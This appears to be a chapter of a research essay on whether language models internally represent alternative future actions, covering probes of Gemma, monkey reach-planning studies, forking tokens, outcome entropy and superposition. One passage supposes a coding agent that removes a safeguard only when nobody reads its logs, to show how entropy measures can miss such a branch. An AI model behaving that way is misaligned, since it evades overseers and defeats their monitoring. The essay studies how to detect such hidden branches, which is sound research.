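A probe's failure would mean little if the model could not do the task, so Sion first screened models on graphs with two steps per branch. Qwen3-4B chose correctly in 9 of 16 graphs, below the required 70 per cent. Two larger models, Qwen3-32B and OLMo-3.1-32B, scored 61 and 55 per cent. Gemma-4-31B-it got all 40 right, then all 60 in a separate check. With four steps per branch, it got 48 of 60.

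The probe gave each candidate state c a score

s(c) = zᵀUVᵀe(c),

where z is Gemma's activation at the last token before its answer, e(c) is the model's input embedding of the candidate's label, and U and V are learned matrices. Sion trained it on one set of graphs, fixed the layer, the settings and the criterion for success in advance, and ran it once on a sealed test set. The test used pairs of graphs that differed in the unchosen branch but had the same best action, and a pair counted only if the probe named the right state in both. Guessing among six candidates would succeed in 1/36 of pairs, or about 0.028.

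The probe succeeded in 2.0% of the 293 pairs. A text baseline that used no activations, only seven features of the text and the model's choice of A or B, succeeded in 19.5%. The probe had to beat four baselines to pass, but it beat only one, which used the average embedding of the prompt and got no pairs right. Comparing the probe only with chance could have been misleading, because a probe that succeeded in 15% of pairs would have been five times better than guessing but still worse than the text baseline.

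### A success that elimination could explain

Sion then went back to the training data to find out why the probe had failed. The probe could not reliably identify even the first state after the chosen action, which the prompt states outright. Other probes could read simpler facts from Gemma's activations, such as which action it would choose (97 to 100 per cent accuracy, depending on the layer). The problem was the input embedding e(c), which represents a label such as "T8" but not its place in this particular graph. The probe had failed to learn how to match arbitrary labels to an activation, so the score of 0.020 reflects the probe's limitations more than the contents of Gemma's activations.

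Replacing the embedding with Gemma's activation as it reads each label made a large difference. The new probe found the first state on the chosen branch about 96 per cent of the time. In the best settings, it found the target on the unchosen branch in up to 82 per cent of graphs and in 69 per cent of pairs. This looks like good evidence that Gemma represents the branch it doesn't choose.

Each graph has only two second-step states, P2 and T8 in the example, so a decoder that can tell which one lies on the chosen branch also knows that the other doesn't. Sion built a control that predicted the chosen branch's second state and then answered with the other. It succeeded in 0.818 of pairs, against 0.688 for the probe that looked for the unchosen state directly. The probe's accuracy is therefore not evidence of anything beyond elimination, though this result doesn't prove that the probe was using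 elimination. Testing more graphs would not have helped, because a decoder could have inferred the unchosen state from the chosen one in all of them. Sion had already prepared a confirmatory test of the new probe, but cancelled it.

The ratios in the previous section's path study have a related weakness, because they do not hold the chosen path fixed.

### Worlds that differ only in the rejected branch

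For the third attempt, Sion redesigned the graphs so that the unchosen branch splits in two. In the example, M3 would now lead to both T8 and W6. In one version, T8 leads to a reward and W6 to a dead end, and in the matched version they swap. The best action, the chosen branch and the list of labels are the same in both. The dead end has as many states as the rewarded path, because in earlier drafts a decoder could find the answer by counting how often each label appeared.

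The order of the rules also matters. Activations don't depend on later tokens, so Sion placed the rules that differ between the two versions after the two labels that the probe compares. Gemma's activations at those labels were therefore bit-for-bit identical in both versions.

A decoder that sees only the choice, the labels and these unchanged activations cannot be right more than half the time. It receives the same input in both versions. Suppose it answers T8 with probability p and W6 with probability q. It is right with probability p in the first version and q in the second, so its average accuracy is

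(p + q)/2 ≤ 1/2,

because p and q cannot add up to more than 1. Elimination based on the chosen branch falls under this limit, since the chosen branch never changes. To do better, a probe has to use something that differs between the versions, which here means the activation just before the answer. A higher score would still not show that Gemma had followed the rejected branch, because that activation might only contain traces of the changed rules.

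Sion also had to correct the statistics. The original plan counted pairs in which both answers were right and took 0.25 as chance, as if the two answers were independent coin flips. But a decoder that always gives opposite answers for the two versions, with no information about which answer belongs to which version, gets both right half the time and both wrong the other half. It therefore scores 0.5, and in simulations the original rule declared it a success every time. The final test instead used accuracy on individual graphs, with 0.5 as chance.

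The first run was inconclusive because the probe identified the first state on the chosen branch, out of twelve candidates, in only 40 per cent of cases. Sion had required 80 per cent before interpreting anything else. With more training graphs and a different layer, accuracy rose to 89 per cent. The probe also identified which state continued the chosen branch 76 per cent of the time. For the unchosen branch, it was right 52.1 per cent of the time (95 per cent interval 48.0 to 55.7), which is consistent with guessing.

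### What a failed search can rule out

The last result is more informative than the first, because this probe had successfully read comparable facts about the chosen branch. It is still far from proof that Gemma had no representation of the rejected branch, since the interval allows a small effect. Sion calculated that a new test with 600 groups of graphs would have only about a 35 per cent chance of detecting a true accuracy of about 52 per cent, and decided not to run one. The matched experiment is therefore exploratory, and it covers only one model and one type of probe.

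The probe may also have been reading activations from the wrong position. Accuracy rose to 70 per cent when the changed rules came before the labels, so that the activations at the labels could differ too. A decoder given only the label activations did no better than chance, and the strongest control reached 52 per cent. Sion ran these comparisons after seeing the main results, but they suggest that some information about the rejected branch is available when the probe can combine the activation before the answer with those at the labels. The comparisons don't show whether Gemma combines these activations in the same way.

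Keeping the rejected branch available would also do little to help Gemma in this task. It could find the larger reward and trace it back to an action without working out where the other branch goes, and the other branch can't become relevant again once it has answered. An agent waiting for a test result may need either branch, so a negative result on these graphs is weak evidence about such an agent.

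Sion uses these attempts to separate three claims. The first is that the activations contain information about a possible future. The matched graphs test this, along with controls for reading the prompt and for elimination. The second is that the network constructed or updated that information during the run, for example by following a branch step by step. To test this, researchers would have to vary how much searching a task requires and look for corresponding changes inside the network. The third is that the information influences the choice, and testing this requires an intervention. Evidence for one claim does not establish the next, and Sion's experiments addressed only the first.

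Suppressing "rabbit" in Claude tested the third claim, and the test could succeed without showing how the model had arrived at the word. *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs* (2026) makes a similar distinction for stories, separately measuring how well future events can be decoded and how steering affects them.

### When two single plans look like one double plan

Elimination can produce an alternative that the network never represented. Averaging can produce one too, and it needs no probe.

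Imagine a hundred sessions in which the coding agent is waiting for its test results. In half of them it has planned only to merge, and in the other half only to revert. If m and r are the activation patterns for the two plans, the average activation is

½m + ½r.

The average would be the same if the agent held both plans at half strength in every session, but the variance across sessions would differ. If the agent holds only one plan in each session, the strength of "merge" is 1 in some sessions and 0 in the others, with a variance of 0.25. If it holds both plans at half strength, the strength of "merge" is 0.5 every time and the variance is zero.

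Neuroscientists have argued over this problem for years, using monkey experiments with a task that closely resembles contingent planning. In *Neural correlates of reaching decisions in dorsal premotor cortex*, Cisek and Kalaska (2005) showed monkeys two possible targets for a reach and only later gave a cue that identified the correct one. They recorded from the dorsal premotor cortex, an area that prepares movements. Many neurons there fire most before reaches in one preferred direction. While both targets were possible, 43 per cent of these neurons fired if either target lay near their preferred direction, and together they produced a separate signal for each reach. After the cue, the signal for the correct target grew and the other faded. Cisek and Kalaska concluded that the brain specifies several reaches at once and then eliminates all but one.

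*Motor planning under uncertainty* points out that experiments of this kind used single electrodes, which record only a few neurons at a time. Researchers had to combine many trials to estimate what the whole population was doing. The two signals could therefore come from two plans on every trial, or from a single plan per trial that was sometimes for one target and sometimes for the other.

Cisek and Kalaska used an analysis to rule out guessing. They pooled trials in which the correct target turned out to be the neuron's preferred one with trials in which it was the opposite one, and measured how often the neuron was more active than on trials where both targets lay at right angles to its preferred direction. The neuron should exceed this level about half the time if the monkey picks a target at random and plans only that reach, but nearly always if the monkey plans both reaches.

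Dekleva, Kording and Miller (2018), in *Single reach plans in dorsal premotor cortex during a two-target task*, found a flaw in this test. They simulated monkeys that planned only one reach at a time. When the monkeys guessed evenly between the targets, the test correctly gave about 50 per cent. When they nearly always started with the same target, it wrongly indicated two plans. If a monkey always begins by planning a reach to the right, a neuron that prefers rightward reaches will be active before the cue whichever target turns out to be correct, so it seems to respond to both. Neurons that prefer leftward reaches should show the reverse, which would reveal that there was only one plan. But the analysis probably discards many of them, because it excludes neurons whose tuning on two-target trials doesn't match their tuning on single-target trials.

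To avoid pooling, Dekleva and colleagues recorded more than a hundred neurons at once in each of two monkeys. They summarised the activity at each moment as a point in a ten-dimensional space and measured how close it was to the points from trials with only one target. On those single-target trials, this distance identified the planned direction 97 to 98 per cent of the time. They also defined an index that runs from 0, for activity that resembles one plan, to 1, for activity that resembles both.

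They also checked that the index would detect two plans if they existed, a check that Sion's first probe lacked. In simulations of monkeys with two plans, 84 per cent of the activity for one animal and 87 per cent for the other scored above 0.2. In the real two-target trials, only 6 and 3 per cent did, not much more than the 3 and 1 per cent in single-target trials. When averaged over trials, however, the same recordings seemed to show two plans.

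The single plans also matched what the monkeys did. In one session, 88 per cent of the early activity on left-right trials indicated a reach to the right. When the monkey received no cue and had to choose for itself, it went right on 11 of 16 trials. Many of its mistakes came from sticking with the first plan, or returning to it, after the cue had pointed the other way. The monkeys behaved as if they made one plan and revised it when the cue required, though they sometimes failed to revise it.

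The dispute is not settled. Dekleva and colleagues acknowledge that their monkeys may have used a simpler strategy than those in earlier studies, because the task had loose time limits and required no memorising. They also acknowledge that longer training might produce double plans. *Bounded rational decision-making models suggest capacity-limited concurrent motor planning* lists several other experiments that favour parallel plans, including one in which a monkey did not know which of two rules would apply. It treats the single-plan result as an alternative interpretation.

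A monkey's neurons respond a little differently each time it sees the same targets, but a language model normally computes the same activations each time it processes the same prompt. Researchers can also record every unit in the model at once, so they don't need to average over cases to reduce noise. The "rabbit" and "habit" features in Claude were both active on a single prompt at a single token, so averaging over cases cannot explain why both appeared.

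It could explain other results. The steering vectors in *What's the plan?* average activations over many first lines. If the model planned only "night" after some of those lines and only "light" after others, the average would point towards both, even though the model never planned for both at once. The mutual information in the path study is also calculated over many prompts. Averaging over token positions carries the same risk, since a network might represent one option at one token and another at the next. *Vacillation, indecision and hesitation in moment-by-moment decoding of monkey motor cortex* addresses the equivalent problem in time by using simultaneous recordings to follow a monkey's decision within a single trial. A similar test for a language model would decode both options from the same activation in the same run, and check that the decoder outputs only one when the model has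 only one plan.

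## Can a hidden state show how open the outcome still is?

Sion's probes had to identify a specific branch that the model had rejected. An easier question is whether an activation shows that more than one outcome is still possible. To train or check a probe for this, researchers need an independent measure of how open the outcome is, which they get by having the model finish the same text many times.

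### Counting the endings

Suppose the coding agent has found a bug and will either fix it or ask the user what to do. Researchers stop the agent at one token, sample 100 continuations from exactly that point, and count how they end. The shares form the outcome distribution at that token, and its entropy measures how open the outcome is:

H = −Σ p × log₂ p,

where the sum runs over the possible outcomes. If half the continuations end in a fix and half in a question, the entropy is 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 1 = 1 bit. If 97 end in a fix and 3 in a question, it is 0.97 × 0.044 + 0.03 × 5.06, or about 0.19 bits.

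Outcome entropy can differ sharply from next-token entropy. If a line break is almost certain to come next, the next-token entropy is near zero even when the outcome entropy is 1 bit. If an agent is certain to fix the bug but equally likely to start with "I'll" or "I will", the next-token entropy is 1 bit and the outcome entropy is zero.

*Fork Where the Model Changes Its Mind* (2026) gives an example from a maths solution by the open reasoning model OLMo-3.1-32B-Think. The researchers estimated the chance of a correct final answer at each of 128 line breaks by sampling 16 completions from each one. Of the ten places where the model was least certain of its wording, six came after every sampled completion was already ending in the correct answer.

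### Words that change the outcome

Bigelow, Holtzman and colleagues (2024), in *Forking Paths in Neural Text Generation*, used resampling to look for forking tokens, which are single tokens after which the outcome distribution shifts sharply. They had GPT-3.5 answer a question by taking the most likely token at each step. At each position t, they then tried every token w with a probability of at least 5 per cent and sampled 30 continuations from each. The outcome distribution at t is the weighted average

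o(t) = Σ p(w) × o(t, w),

where o(t, w) is the distribution of final answers once the model has written w.

One question depended on identifying an American actress born on 19 June 1972. The correct answer, Robin Tunney, was the most likely outcome until the 34th token, when the model wrote "Mia" and nearly all the probability moved to Mia Sara, who was born on the same day of a different year. Some forking tokens looked trivial. In one word problem, the most likely answer switched between $504 and $3,528 depending on whether the model opened a parenthesis. The share of questions with at least one sharp shift ranged from zero in a coin-flip task to 63 per cent in a task about joining the last letters of names.

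Bigelow and colleagues suggest that unexpected forking tokens may mean that models decide the outcome as they write, without planning it. But the same shift in outcome would occur if the network already represented both answers and the sampled word selected one of them. Resampling measures only what the model writes, so it cannot distinguish these explanations.

With only 30 samples per token, some apparent shifts are also noise. If an answer's true probability is p, its estimate from S samples has a standard error of

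√(p(1 − p) / S),

which for p = 0.5 is 0.09 with 30 samples and 0.016 with 1,000. Bigelow, Zur and colleagues (2026), in *Forking Fast*, took up to 1,000 samples per token from an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. Most of the small fluctuations disappeared, leaving long, nearly flat stretches separated by a few sharp shifts. The forking tokens are therefore real, but a probe trained on outcome distributions from few samples is learning from noisy targets.

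### Reading the outcome distribution from activations

Resampling at every token is expensive. Bigelow and colleagues needed about a million tokens to analyse a single answer. Zur, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *Are language models aware of the road not taken?*, tested whether the activations already contain the result. They estimated the outcome distribution at each token of Llama-3.2 3B's answers to ten algebra word problems, and trained linear probes to predict it from the activation at the same token. Their measure of error was the KL divergence,

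KL = Σ o(a) × log [o(a) / q(a)],

where o(a) is the sampled share of answer a and q(a) is the probe's prediction. A perfect prediction scores 0.

The probe's error at the eighth layer was 0.11, compared with 0.85 for a baseline that always predicts the most common answer. The researchers then ran the same text through a different model, Gemma 2 2B, and trained probes on its activations. Gemma had not written the text, so its activations could contain information about Llama's likely answers only through the wording. The error of these probes was 0.19, so Gemma's activations were enough to achieve about nine-tenths of the improvement over the baseline.

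Zur and colleagues interpret the remaining gap as information about Llama's decisions that does not appear in the text. That may be right, but Gemma is also the smaller model and may represent the algebra less well. A control with a larger model would be more convincing. The low errors may also make the probe look better than it is, because the held-out token positions apparently came from the same ten texts as the training positions. If the distribution hardly changes between forking tokens, a probe can do well on a held-out token by matching it to nearby tokens from training.

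In a second experiment, Zur and colleagues tried to change the outcome. One problem said that a book makes a 10 per cent profit when sold for 27.50, and asked for the profit or loss at 25.75. The correct answer is a 3 per cent profit, but at the 114th token Llama wrote "loss", and the outcome distribution shifted towards a 3 per cent loss. To steer the model back, they computed a steering vector from 500 solutions that ended in the correct answer and 500 that did not. They added it at one token and every token generated after it.

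Steering towards the correct answer worked fairly well before the word "loss" and almost never after it. Across the whole text, steering success correlated with the probability of that answer without steering (0.57). The average correlation for the four problems tested was 0.64. Zur and colleagues conclude that steering works best while the model still has alternative paths available.

A constant push towards an answer would produce much the same pattern even if the model stored no alternatives. Suppose steering always adds 2 to the natural logarithm of an answer's odds. An answer with a probability of 0.5 rises to 0.88, a gain of 0.38, while one with a probability of 0.01 rises to 0.07, a gain of 0.06. The drop after "loss" may also have come from the text itself. The model reads that word at every later step, and a conclusion of "profit" would contradict it, whatever the activations still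 contained. The four problems were also unusually open, since the researchers chose ones on which the model's most common answer came up only four to six times in ten.

### Forecasts before the first word

For open questions, different wordings of the same answer should count as one outcome. Semantic entropy is the entropy over groups of sampled answers that share a meaning, such as "Paris" and "It's Paris". Kossen, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Semantic Entropy Probes*, sampled ten answers to each question, labelled the question's semantic entropy as high or low, and trained a linear classifier to predict the label from a single activation. The classifier could detect the difference even from the activation at the last token of the question, before the model had written anything.

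Some information about the spread of possible answers is therefore available very early. But a network can have high semantic entropy without representing each of those answers. A model that has never learned the date of an obscure battle may give a different year each time without having represented any of them before it starts to write. Answers with low semantic entropy can also be wrong. On questions about common misconceptions, *The Confidence Manifold* (2026) found that semantic entropy separated wrong answers from right ones only slightly better than chance, because models often repeat misconceptions with confidence.

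Other probes predict the outcome itself. In *Language Models Can Predict Their Own Behavior*, Ashok and May (2025) trained linear probes on the last token of the prompt to predict which answer Llama 3.1 8B would give after writing an explanation. They set a confidence threshold for each probe, aiming for at least 90 per cent accuracy, and let the model write its explanation only when the probe's confidence fell below the threshold. Across 27 classification datasets, this reduced computation by 65 per cent on average and lowered accuracy by at most 1.4 percentage points.

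The probes also forecast whether the model would refuse or abstain. On three datasets, they made confident forecasts for 15, 44 and 83 per cent of the prompts, and more than 90 per cent of those forecasts were right. A reliable, confident forecast suggests that the outcome is nearly settled before the model writes its first word. An unconfident forecast is harder to interpret, because the outcome may still be open or the probe may be unable to detect it.

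### When does a reasoning model commit?

When models reason in writing, researchers can look for commitment at many points. Published estimates of when models commit range from before the first word of the reasoning to near its end.

Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, found the earliest signs of the answer, before the reasoning began. They studied five models with up to 9 billion parameters on four kinds of yes-or-no question. In most tests, a linear probe at the last token before the reasoning ranked a case that would end in "yes" above one that would end in "no" more than 90 per cent of the time. On logical deduction, where writing out the reasoning helped accuracy most, the figure was 69 to 88 per cent. Steering along the probe's direction while the model reasoned often flipped the answer. In one example, the steered model's reasoning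 supported the new answer with the false claim that Lionel Messi is a basketball player.

An answer that a probe can read this early may still change. In a task about spotting anachronisms, probes predicted every model's usual answer almost perfectly from early activations. But when Cox and colleagues replaced the reasoning with a misleading version, every model changed its answer in more than half of the cases they tested.

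In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) studied two much larger reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS 120B. On MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test that relies mainly on recall, probes predicted the final answer well from the start of the reasoning, long before another language model could infer it from the text. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, the probes started near chance and improved gradually. Linear probes on a single token did little better than guessing on either test. The successful probes combined activations from all the tokens so far, so information about the answer may be spread over many positions.

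In one MMLU question about Python, the probe reached 90 per cent confidence in an answer that was correct for Python 2. The model then corrected its reasoning to Python 3, the version in the question, and switched to a different answer. The probe's prediction changed with it. A high reading therefore indicates the answer the model is heading towards at that moment, which can still change.

A probe may also detect an option only because the model is about to mention it. Han, Kim and Jeon (2026), in *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision*, gave Qwen3.5-4B puzzles with several candidate answers and trained probes on the token just before the model first named a wrong candidate. The probes identified that candidate 96.6 per cent of the time, but the eventual answer only 22.1 per cent of the time, close to the 18.6 per cent expected from guessing. A probe that detects "revert" in a coding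 agent's reasoning might similarly do so only because the agent is about to explain why reverting is a bad idea.

This does not explain every early reading. When Han and colleagues tested Qwen3-8B on MMLU with a probe that drew on all earlier positions, the final answer was much easier to read than the next candidate. The two experiments used different models, tasks and probes, so the reason for the reversal is unclear.

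Another way to date commitment is to interrupt the model. Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, cut the reasoning off after each sentence and forced an immediate answer. If pᵢ is the model's confidence in that answer after sentence i, they place the commitment boundary at the sentence with the largest rise,

i* = the i that maximises pᵢ − pᵢ₋₁.

In gpt-oss-20b, this rise was typically 4.6 times as large as the next largest. The boundary came 43 to 68 per cent of the way through that model's reasoning, depending on the task, but only 13 to 23 per cent of the way through in a Gemma 4 model. Changing numbers in the text affected the answer much more before the boundary than after it. With 20 per cent of the numbers changed, gpt-oss-20b kept its answer in 61 per cent of runs when the changes came before the boundary and 95 per cent when they came after.

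Scalena and colleagues excluded questions that the model could answer correctly without reasoning, and any in which reasoning raised its confidence by less than 0.5. This selection favours sharp boundaries in the middle of the reasoning. A forced answer also doesn't capture the full outcome distribution. As they acknowledge, a sentence could move a lot of probability from one answer to another without changing which answer is most likely.

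*How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026) uses a stricter criterion, under which a model has committed only once it gives the correct answer at one interruption and every later one. On the paper's digit-carrying tasks, models usually met this criterion near the end of their reasoning. The disagreement over when models commit is therefore partly about definitions. An answer can be predictable from the start, become the model's choice halfway through, and still be open to change until the last few sentences.

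The interruptions also revealed some specific alternatives. Before the boundary, the models often gave, with fairly high confidence, an answer they later dropped. When gpt-oss-20b attempted the same maths problem again, most of these temporary answers came back. But each forced answer reveals only one option, so the model may have held only one answer at a time and replaced it, much as Dekleva's monkeys seemed to revise a single reach.

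### Alternatives or difficulty?

Outcomes tend to be more open for hard questions, so a probe could appear to measure openness when it only detects difficulty. Suppose 10 of 100 easy questions and 80 of 100 hard ones have open outcomes. A probe that labels every hard question open and every easy one closed is right 90 + 80 = 170 times out of 200, or 85 per cent of the time, but it cannot distinguish the hard questions that are open from those that are closed.

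Two results suggest that a probe may measure how difficult a question is instead of how open the outcome still is. In *Is Discrete Difficulty Sufficient?* (2026), the entropy that a probe predicted for maths problems rose steadily with their official difficulty level, and the researchers interpret the probe as measuring difficulty. *Temporal Predictors of Outcome in Reasoning Language Models* (2025) reports that a probe could predict whether an answer would be correct after only four tokens of reasoning. When easy and hard questions were considered separately, its accuracy stayed almost constant as the reasoning went on, whereas a probe that tracked how open the outcome was should have become more accurate.

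Much of this information is also available from the text alone, without activations. In *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures*, Subhnil, Belkhiter and colleagues (2026) trained a probe to predict whether the reasoning of two Qwen3 models would end in a correct answer. It scored 0.81, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. A classifier that used only features of the text, such as sentence length and how often the model backtracked, scored 0.77 to 0.78.

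Subhnil and colleagues also resampled the wrong solutions to see whether they could still have reached a correct answer. In the 8-billion-parameter model, the probe wrongly predicted success for 81 per cent of solutions in which a single step had put the correct answer out of reach. It made the same error for 47 per cent of solutions that could have been rescued until the end. We would expect this difference if the probe partly measured how settled the answer was, whether right or wrong. But a second probe, trained differently on the same activations, made the error more often on the solutions that could have been rescued, so the pattern depends on the probe as well as the model.

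Researchers could separate difficulty from openness by experiment. Hou and Tang's puzzles have two, four or six valid solutions, and researchers could select puzzles that a model solves equally often but with different amounts of variation in its answers. If a probe still predicted the spread of answers, it would be measuring more than difficulty. Researchers could also compare activations before and after a forking token, which keeps the prompt fixed, but the probe might then respond to the new token itself.

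### What a measure of openness leaves out

A reading of 1 bit does not identify the branches, because the coding agent has the same entropy whether it is equally likely to fix or ask, or equally likely to merge or revert. Probes that predict the whole outcome distribution, like those of Zur and colleagues, identify the possible outcomes but not the question that will decide between them.

Each of the three agents from the first section merges with a probability of 0.8, so each has an outcome entropy of 0.72 bits. Once the test result arrives, the entropy falls to zero for the agent that merges after a pass and for the one that merges after a failure, but stays at 0.72 for the agent that ignores the tests. The fall shows that the result decides the outcome for the first two agents, but not which result leads each of them to merge. A replanner's entropy would fall in the same way.

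Entropy can also be low when a plan has an important branch. Suppose an agent removes a safeguard only when nobody is reading its logs. If a reviewer is present in 97 per cent of sessions, the outcome entropy is 0.19 bits, which makes the outcome look almost settled. If every sampled session includes a reviewer, the entropy is zero, even if the agent's activations contain information about what it would do without one.

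## Can one activation vector hold several future options at once?

Outcome entropy does not show how a network stores the possible outcomes, or whether it stores them at all. A coding agent that may either fix a bug or revert a change could keep the two options at different token positions, or add them together in a single activation vector. Researchers use "superposition" both for this kind of sum and for another arrangement that does not involve alternative outcomes.

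### Packed features and rival options

Feature superposition means representing more features than a vector space has dimensions. In *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022), Elhage and colleagues showed that small networks learn to do this when only a few features are active at a time. For example, two dimensions can represent three features if their directions v₁, v₂ and v₃ are unit vectors 120 degrees apart. When only the first feature is active, the activation is v₁. Its inner products with the three directions, which measure how far it points along each, are 1, −0.5 and −0.5, so a threshold at zero identifies the active feature. The representation fails when all three features are equally active, because v₁ + v₂ + v₃ = 0, which is also the activation when none of them is active.

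These three features could stand for "French", "plural" and "angry", and a sentence can be all three. A superposition of options needs features for outcomes that exclude one another. Let r be the direction for reverting the change and b the direction for fixing the bug. The activation

h = 0.6r + 0.4b

then carries both options, with more weight on reverting. If r and b are perpendicular unit vectors, the inner products h·r and h·b give the weights back directly.

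Packed features are rarely perpendicular, though. If r·b = 0.5, the inner products are 0.8 and 0.7, and both options look stronger than they are. Solving the two equations

x + 0.5y = 0.8 and 0.5x + y = 0.7

recovers the true weights, x = 0.6 and y = 0.4. A probe that looked only for fixing would do worse. Given an activation of 0.6r, with no fixing in it at all, it would still read 0.3.

The weights don't have to be probabilities either. If later layers multiply weights of 0.6 and 0.4 by ten and apply a softmax, the agent reverts the change 88 per cent of the time. The sum also doesn't show whether the options are alternatives, because an agent that plans to revert the change and then fix the bug properly might have exactly the same activation.

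### How a sum loses the pairing

Suppose the agent has two choices to make. It will either fix the bug (A) or revert the change (B), and afterwards it will either rerun the tests (C) or notify the author (D). A sensible agent would rerun the tests after a fix and notify the author after reverting. If the network represents each action by its own direction and gives both branches equal weight, its activation is

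½(a + c) + ½(b + d) = ½(a + b + c + d).

A confused agent would notify the author after a fix and rerun the tests after reverting. Its activation is

½(a + d) + ½(b + c) = ½(a + b + c + d).

The two vectors are identical, so no probe or intervention on this activation could distinguish these agents. The sum records which actions are possible at each step but not which actions go together across steps.

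Giving each combination its own direction solves the problem. The sensible agent's activation is then ½p(AC) + ½p(BD), and the confused agent's is ½p(AD) + ½p(BC). However, the number of directions grows quickly with the number of steps. With ten options at each of two steps, representing actions separately takes 20 directions, while representing combinations takes 100. With five steps, separate actions take 50 directions and combinations take 100,000.

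A network can sometimes represent which actions go together by adding just one direction. In the two-step example, both agents choose A half the time and C half the time. The probability of A and C together is 0.5 for the sensible agent, 0 for the confused one, and 0.25 for an agent whose choices are independent. A direction that tracks this probability would be enough. The network could also store the two branches at different token positions. In either case, researchers who look only for the separate actions will miss the difference between the two plans.

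### A probability distribution in a vector

The best evidence that a single activation can represent several mutually exclusive possibilities, each with its own weight, comes from small transformers and artificial data. A process with a hidden state generates the data, and that state determines how likely each token is.

Imagine a server that is either healthy or faulty and writes a message every minute. A healthy server writes "error" 10 per cent of the time and a faulty one 60 per cent. After each message, there is a 10 per cent chance that the state changes. An observer who starts out undecided and then reads "error" should put the probability that the server was faulty at

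(0.5 × 0.6) / (0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.1) = 0.86.

Allowing for a change of state brings this down to 0.79, and the probability that the next message is also "error" is 0.49. In general, if b(i) is the current probability of state i, and T(x; i→j) is the probability that state i produces token x and moves to state j, the update is

b′(j) = Σᵢ b(i) × T(x; i→j) / P(x),

where P(x) is the total probability of the token. The list of probabilities b is called the belief state.

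A network that learns to predict the messages is never given the server's state. But the belief state contains everything in the past messages that helps to predict future ones. Histories that lead to different belief states usually call for different predictions, so a good predictor has to compute the belief state or something equivalent. A transformer could in principle recompute it at every position, and experiments are needed to determine whether it keeps the whole distribution in one activation.

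Shai, Marzen and colleagues tested this in *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream* (2024). One of their processes had three hidden states, so each belief state is a point in a triangle whose corners stand for certainty. The possible belief states form an intricate fractal pattern. The researchers calculated the correct belief state b for each input and fitted a linear regression from the trained network's activation h,

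b̂ = Wh + c,

choosing W and c to make the average of ‖b − b̂‖² as small as possible. The predicted points reproduced the fractal. In a second process, some belief states gave the same prediction for the next token but different predictions for later ones. The activations still distinguished them, although the researchers had to combine several layers to see this.

A point halfway along one side of the triangle does represent a mixture of two possibilities that cannot both be true. But these possibilities concern the present state of the source, not a choice the network has yet to make. The researchers could also list the source's hidden states in advance, which nobody can do for ordinary language.

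A later paper by Shai and colleagues, *Transformers learn factored representations* (2026), is directly relevant to the pairing problem. When a process consists of several independent parts, transformers tend to represent each part in its own subspace. This takes far fewer dimensions than giving every combination its own direction, and it loses no information as long as the parts are independent. But early in training, the networks tended to use separate subspaces even when the parts were linked, which made them somewhat less accurate. A network with the same tendency might represent "fix or revert" and "rerun or notify" separately and lose the connection between them.

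### Feeding back a vector instead of a word

When a language model reasons in writing, each sampled word commits the text to one option. If the final activation gives "fix" a probability of 0.6 and "revert" a probability of 0.4, the next input is still only one of those words. Hao, Sukhbaatar and colleagues removed this sampling in *Training Large Language Models to Reason in a Continuous Latent Space* (2024). Their model takes its own final activation as the next input for a fixed number of steps before it returns to words. They call each of these activations a continuous thought.

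"Training Large Language Models to Reason in a Continuous Latent Space" describes a GPT-2 model trained on written solutions whose steps were gradually replaced with continuous thoughts, which are activation vectors fed back into the model as input. On logic puzzles that amount to finding a path through a graph, the model got 97 per cent right, compared with about 78 per cent for written reasoning. When the researchers switched it back to words after one continuous thought, the model spread its probability over several possible next steps. They interpreted this as a search along several paths at once. But a version with a fixed placeholder token in place of each continuous thought did almost as well, so the vectors fed back can't explain most of the improvement.

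*Reasoning by Superposition* (2025) proves that such a search is possible. It describes a two-layer transformer that decides which of two nodes can be reached from a starting node. If S is the set of nodes reached so far and u(v) is the vector for node v, the continuous thought is

t = (1/√|S|) × Σ u(v), summed over all v in S.

The first layer copies each edge's two nodes into the token for that edge. In the second layer, the current thought attends to every edge that starts at a node in S and adds the nodes where those edges end, so one step extends all the paths together.

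The graph from the path study has two correct paths, "1 5 11 2" and "1 14 7 2", and a decoy, "1 21 16 9". After one step, the thought contains nodes 1, 5, 14 and 21, each with a weight of 1/√4 = 0.5. After two steps, it also contains 11, 7 and 16, and each of the seven nodes has a weight of 0.38. After three steps, it also contains 2 and 9, and each of the nine nodes has a weight of 0.33. An unreachable node has a weight of zero, so the network can answer correctly without having chosen a path.

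This vector is a sum of separate nodes, so it has the same weakness as the sum of separate actions. After two steps, it does not record that 5 leads to 11 and 14 leads to 7. The network can look up the edges in the prompt, and the task only requires finding which nodes are reachable. To write out a route, the network would have to search the edges again. The construction is therefore an exact example of one vector holding a set of candidates, but the vector does not store whole branches.

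Networks trained on this task seem to learn something similar. *Reasoning by Superposition* measured the inner product between each continuous thought and each node's vector. Nodes reachable within the number of steps taken so far scored much higher than more distant ones, and the most recently reached nodes scored highest. The pattern held across training runs with different random seeds.

*Emergence of Superposition* (Zhu, Hao and colleagues, 2025) explains why training does not simply push the network towards one path. The analysis follows a quantity that measures how strongly attention favours edges that continue the current search. This quantity grows at first and then, under mild assumptions, stays bounded. Without that bound, a small difference in weight could nearly eliminate one of the paths. Suppose two nodes have weights of 0.5 and 0.4 in the current thought, and attention to their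 edges is proportional to the exponential of the weight times a strength. At a strength of 2, the first gets 1.2 times as much attention as the second. At a strength of 50, it gets 148 times as much.

### Models that collapse to one option

Language models are not usually trained from the start on graphs and continuous thoughts. *The Illusion of Superposition?* (2026) compares three ways of getting a model to reason in vectors. The simplest feeds an existing model weighted averages of word vectors, such as 0.6 of "fix" and 0.4 of "revert", without further training. The second fine-tunes an existing model to produce continuous thoughts, and the third trains a model with them from scratch. The researchers looked for several candidate solutions in the activations using trained probes and the logit lens, which applies the model's final conversion into word scores to an earlier layer.

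Signs of superposition appeared only in the models trained from scratch. In the other two cases, the candidates collapsed to one or the model used a shortcut that did not need them. The proof that a transformer can search many paths at once is therefore weak evidence that an existing language model will do so when given vectors in place of words.

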